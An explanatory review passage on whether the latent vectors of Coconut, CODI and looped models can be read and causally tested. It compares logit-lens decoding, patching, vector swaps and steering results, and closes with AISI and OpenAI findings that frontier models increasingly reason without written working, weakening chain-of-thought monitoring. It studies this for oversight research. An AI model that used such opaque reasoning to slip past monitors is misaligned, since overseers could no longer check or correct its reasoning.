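Looped models, such as Huginn, still write text, but they send each token's vector through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to imitate deeper computation without a longer sequence. For example, a block of four layers that runs 32 times has the depth of 128 layers.

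### What each design hides

Coconut and CODI pass on the result of each step as a vector instead of readable text. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that many of these studies use, six latent steps allow up to 84 layers (seven passes of 12) to run in sequence without producing a readable token. Limits on opaque serial depth that count text as readable therefore don't apply. Researchers have no sentences to label, delete or resample, and they can't recompute the vectors in one parallel pass because each vector depends on the one before.

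However, reasoning in continuous vectors removes several of the difficulties with long traces. The latent phase involves no random sampling, so if a patch changes the answer, the change can't be due to chance. Every operation is differentiable, so gradients can be computed from the answer back through all the steps. The logit lens also suits Coconut unusually well, because Coconut's vectors come from the last layer and the lens therefore shows exactly which tokens the model would have been likely to write at that point.

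In a looped model, only the computation between one token and the next is hidden, so forced answers and resampling apply to its trace as usual. Probes and sparse autoencoders are harder to transfer because the same layer may compute different things on its second and twentieth runs. An attribution graph would need separate nodes for every run. The studies below all concern Coconut and CODI, so they provide little evidence about looped models.

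### Whether the vectors are needed

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B versions of both designs. They used an enlarged version of GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. Each puzzle gives a list of statements, such as "every cat is a mammal", and asks whether something belongs to a category. The table shows percentage accuracy on two of the three datasets.

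| Base model and dataset | Direct answer | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 16.8 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 76.0 | 74.2 | 98.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 30.1 | 59.4 | 35.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama, ProsQA | 87.8 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 99.0 |

The Coconut paper had explained the method's success on such puzzles as a parallel search, in which one vector keeps several possible paths open. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short by inserting its closing marker early. On both sets of puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Models that wrote out their working needed 47–98% of it before their answers settled. The model might still search while it reads the question, but it doesn't need the latent vectors to do so.

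The latent models seem to have done better on the puzzles because they were trained on worked solutions, while the direct-answer models were trained only on questions and answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer directly, with written steps, or with vectors. On the puzzles, answering directly was exactly as accurate as using Coconut's vectors and within 0.4 points of using CODI's.

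On arithmetic, stopping early changed the answers, so the models used at least some of their vectors. But even there, the vectors added little accuracy in the four models with three modes. They raised accuracy by 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2 and 0.9 for Coconut on Llama, and the other two models did slightly better without them. Three of the four had apparently learned to do about as well in a single pass. Written steps were more accurate than vectors in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

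### Reading a solution out of the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then looked for known solutions in the arithmetic models' vectors. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and the task is to find how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. Under the logit lens, 30 is the top token for Coconut's second vector, 40 for its fifth and 70 for its last. The numbers multiplied to get 30 and 40 appear as lower-ranked tokens for the vector just before each result.

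To check this at scale, an algorithm works backwards from the final answer, looking for each step's inputs among the top ten tokens at earlier positions. It counts a solution as found only if every step is there. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found the reference solution in 54% of correctly answered problems, rising to 65% when any of several valid solutions counted and 93% when inputs could also come directly from the question. The other three models reached 65–71% when inputs could come from the question but only 8–17% when they could not, so they mostly store results rather than inputs. As a control, the researchers searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps and found at least one only 2–8% of the time.

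For problems the model answered wrongly, the algorithm found a correct solution 24–36% of the time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that readability could therefore help predict whether an answer is right. However, the search first requires the correct answer to be among the top ten tokens at the answer position. Correct responses always meet this requirement, but only 46.5–56% of wrong ones did. Among the wrong responses that met it, the success rate must have been between 43% and 77%, which is much closer to the rate for correct responses. Much of the gap between correct and wrong responses therefore comes from the final answer rather than the steps leading to it.

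A second method doesn't need a known solution. It takes the top number at each vector, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests each one by changing an input in the question. If the model computed 10 × 3, changing the 3 to a 4 should turn the 30 into a 40. The method runs three such tests for each step. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one test, 84% when each had to pass two, and 67% when each had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower. This evidence is stronger because the number has to change with the question, but the model might still compute a value without using it.

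### Patching an intermediate value

Patching can test whether the model uses the intermediate values. Researchers trained another CODI model on Llama 3.2 1B and gave it 1,000 problems built from 20 templates. In one template, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. Both values usually had high probabilities even when the model's answer was wrong.

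The researchers replaced each vector with an average of vectors from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate value as the original, and dropped when they had a different value, but only if the replaced vector was the third or fifth. Replacing the fifth vector also made the model give the answer implied by the new value far more often than a random vector did, though still not very often, perhaps because the question still contained the original numbers.

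They also removed that alternative source by averaging the question's activations over 50 versions with different numbers, which preserved the type of problem but obscured the numbers. Accuracy fell almost to zero. Restoring the original vectors brought it back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, while vectors with different values didn't help.

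This is good evidence that two of the vectors carry numbers that the model uses. But every problem had exactly two intermediate values in a fixed order, so the researchers knew what to look for. The vectors alone also restored less than half of the accuracy.

### Swapped vectors and shortcuts

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Coconut versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then swapped the five latent vectors between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did the same with written reasoning for comparison. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap, and the share of answers that changed.

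| Model | Vectors: accuracy | Vectors: changed | Text: accuracy | Text: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9% | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8% | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4% | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1% | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9% |

Small edits to the vectors also changed the models' behaviour much less than similar edits to written reasoning did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders and the base model does the reasoning.

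That seems largely right for these models and questions. But the models had learned to use latent steps on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found those steps unnecessary, and many MMLU questions test recall. The comparison with text is also uneven because a written trace may state an answer that the model can copy, so swapping the trace adds misleading instructions as well as removing useful ones.

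Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. They altered the training data for Llama 3 8B so that about 75% of the correct answers were option C. On balanced test questions, the model chose C in about 70% of its mistakes, compared with roughly 30% without the altered data. In another test, they added a passage about the correct answer to each training question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Accuracy was nearly 100% when test questions had such a passage, 13% when they had none, and almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer.

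These results show that a Coconut model can learn a shortcut, but not that latent reasoning makes this more likely. An ordinary model trained on the same data would probably learn it too, but the experiment didn't test one. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors caused by the passages rose from 20% to nearly 100% after the first round of training, when the vectors were introduced. But the second round also gave the model another pass over the biased data.

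### Unequal steps

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent vector at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models from GPT-2 up to Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, this changed 10–20% of answers, or more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it usually changed fewer than 10%. Some steps had much more effect than others, and larger models changed their answers less often. The model never receives a zero vector in normal use, so some answers may have changed because the unfamiliar input disrupted the model, not because the vector's information was missing. The test could also miss information that two vectors share.

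Li and colleagues traced how steps affect one another by altering one step and forcing an answer at each later step. In models that wrote out their reasoning, each step mainly affected the next. In the latent models, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went directly from an early vector to the last. A researcher who assumes the third vector holds the third step of a solution could therefore misread the model.

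They also looked for signs that a model considers two answers at once. They chose yes-or-no questions on which repeated samples gave both answers, and scored each step by the probability of the less likely answer. A score of 0.5 means an even split, and zero means complete commitment. The models favoured one answer from the first steps when they scored the answers in a fixed template, but both answers kept some support until the last step when they read the vectors through a separate prompt. The choice of readout therefore affects when a model appears to commit, a problem that also arises with forced answers in written traces.

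### Steering models with 8 billion parameters

Chang and colleagues make the most optimistic claims. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and found that a linear map could predict the activations of written reasoning steps from the latent vectors. They take this as evidence that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of those steps. But the vectors and the activations come from the same question, so part of the match could come from the question rather than the reasoning. Matching each latent vector with a step from a similar question would test this.

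Their interventions make the claim look even weaker. Removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, while small edits changed 21.5% when they turned a vector towards one associated with the answer and 24.1% when they followed the gradient that makes the correct answer more likely. It's odd for a small edit to have more effect than removing everything, unless the edit adds information that the vectors lacked. Almost any continuous input to a network can be adjusted to favour a chosen answer, so these edits show that the vectors can be used to steer the model, but not what the vectors contained beforehand.

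Chang and colleagues also moved whole sets of vectors from one question to another. They report that this transferred a "reasoning plan" towards the donor's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. But moving the vectors changed only 2.5% of answers, while moving written reasoning changed 95%. If the 48.3% counts every case in which the donor's answer became even slightly more likely, it's about what chance would produce.

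Finally, they used several kinds of edit to improve accuracy, which rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points in every combination of model and test they report. The consistency suggests a real effect, but one of the edits follows a gradient towards the correct answer, which is unknown in normal use. The models are also weak for their size. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.8% as a Coconut model and 60.7% as a CODI model before any edits, whereas R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size, scored about 94% in Venhoff and colleagues' tests.

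### Why the results differ

The studies tested different tasks, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Arithmetic needs particular intermediate numbers, which researchers could decode and patch to change answers. Recall, commonsense and the logic puzzles may need no intermediate result, and on these tasks the vectors had little effect. Li and colleagues found this contrast within the same models, so the difference in tasks is the best-supported explanation.

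The training method matters as well. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's CODI models, each intermediate result was usually at the top of the list, and the share of solutions that passed their tests differed by at most eight percentage points between GPT-2 and Llama. With Coconut, that share was up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2. CODI continues to train the model on written steps, which might keep its vectors closer to words, but nobody has tested this directly.

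A larger model can do more of a short problem in a single pass, so it may rely less on the vectors. This fits the smaller effects in Li and colleagues' larger models and the 10.7% in Chang and colleagues' experiment. But the smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, also use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, whereas Llama 3 8B uses two different matrices. With a shared matrix, a last-layer vector is already in roughly the right form to serve as an input. Chang and colleagues found that latent reasoning worked much better with a shared matrix, so lacking one could make a larger model seem not to use its vectors.

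The interventions also measure different things. Patching a known value into the vector that holds it can reveal an effect that disappears in an average over every kind of question. A fair comparison would require training one 8-billion-parameter model on both arithmetic and recall, then running the swap and the matched patch on each task.

### The easy case

All these models learned from written solutions, so their vectors may be readable because training pushed them to imitate text. The CODI model in the patching study supports this explanation, because the solutions used to train it left out the last calculation and the final answer didn't appear in its vectors either. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their results may be an artifact of such training.

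More direct supervision does seem to make the vectors more regular. A training method called SIM-CoT adds a decoder that links each latent vector to one written step. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, compared GPT-2 models trained with and without it. They measured whether each move from one vector $z_t$ to the next was longer or shorter than the last:

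$$\lambda(t) = \log \frac{\|z_{t+1} - z_t\|}{\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|}$$

If a move is half as long as the one before, $\lambda$ is −0.69. CODI's moves became shorter, while Coconut had a jump at the third step. SIM-CoT made CODI's moves shrink faster and removed Coconut's jump. Duraipandian and colleagues interpret the jump as the model exploring several lines of reasoning, but a long move could have many other causes.

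The positive results still deserve some weight. CODI's loss compares hidden states only where the answer begins, so it didn't require the model to store intermediate results as readable numbers, yet the model did. Coconut's poor results on Llama also show that supervision doesn't guarantee readability.

If a model were trained without written solutions, for example by rewarding only correct answers, nothing would link a vector to a single step or word. The logit lens might return gibberish, in which case both of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's decoding methods would fail because they start from it. Probes and patching can work even if the vectors don't resemble words, but a researcher has to guess which values the model computes. If the model solved a problem in an unfamiliar way, probes for the wrong values would fail just as they would if there were nothing to find. A sparse autoencoder could suggest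 candidates, but someone would still have to interpret them.

None of these studies tested the tools on a long latent computation, which is a separate gap in the evidence. Five or six vectors are enough for a school arithmetic problem, but may not be enough for work that takes an ordinary reasoning model thousands of tokens. Duraipandian and colleagues note that training Coconut and CODI becomes unstable as the number of latent steps grows, because the vectors collapse into similar states.

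### Frontier models that skip the text

The most capable commercial models also do a growing amount of reasoning without writing it down, but this differs from reasoning in continuous vectors because they still produce text one token at a time. When such a model answers immediately, it reasons inside the forward passes over the question and the answer, much as smaller models did over filler tokens.

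The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well new models can reason without written working before they are released. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. The commentary *astra is hard to monitor* mentions AISI's caution that an earlier estimate for Astra might have been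 too high if the model had seen some of the test problems in training.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models solve more without written reasoning when their base models are better at predicting text. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, the technique behind looped models, but OpenAI believes this accounts for little of the decline in its monitorability. If so, most of Astra's unwritten reasoning takes place in ordinary forward passes, where the single-pass tools apply, though only OpenAI has access to the model's weights.
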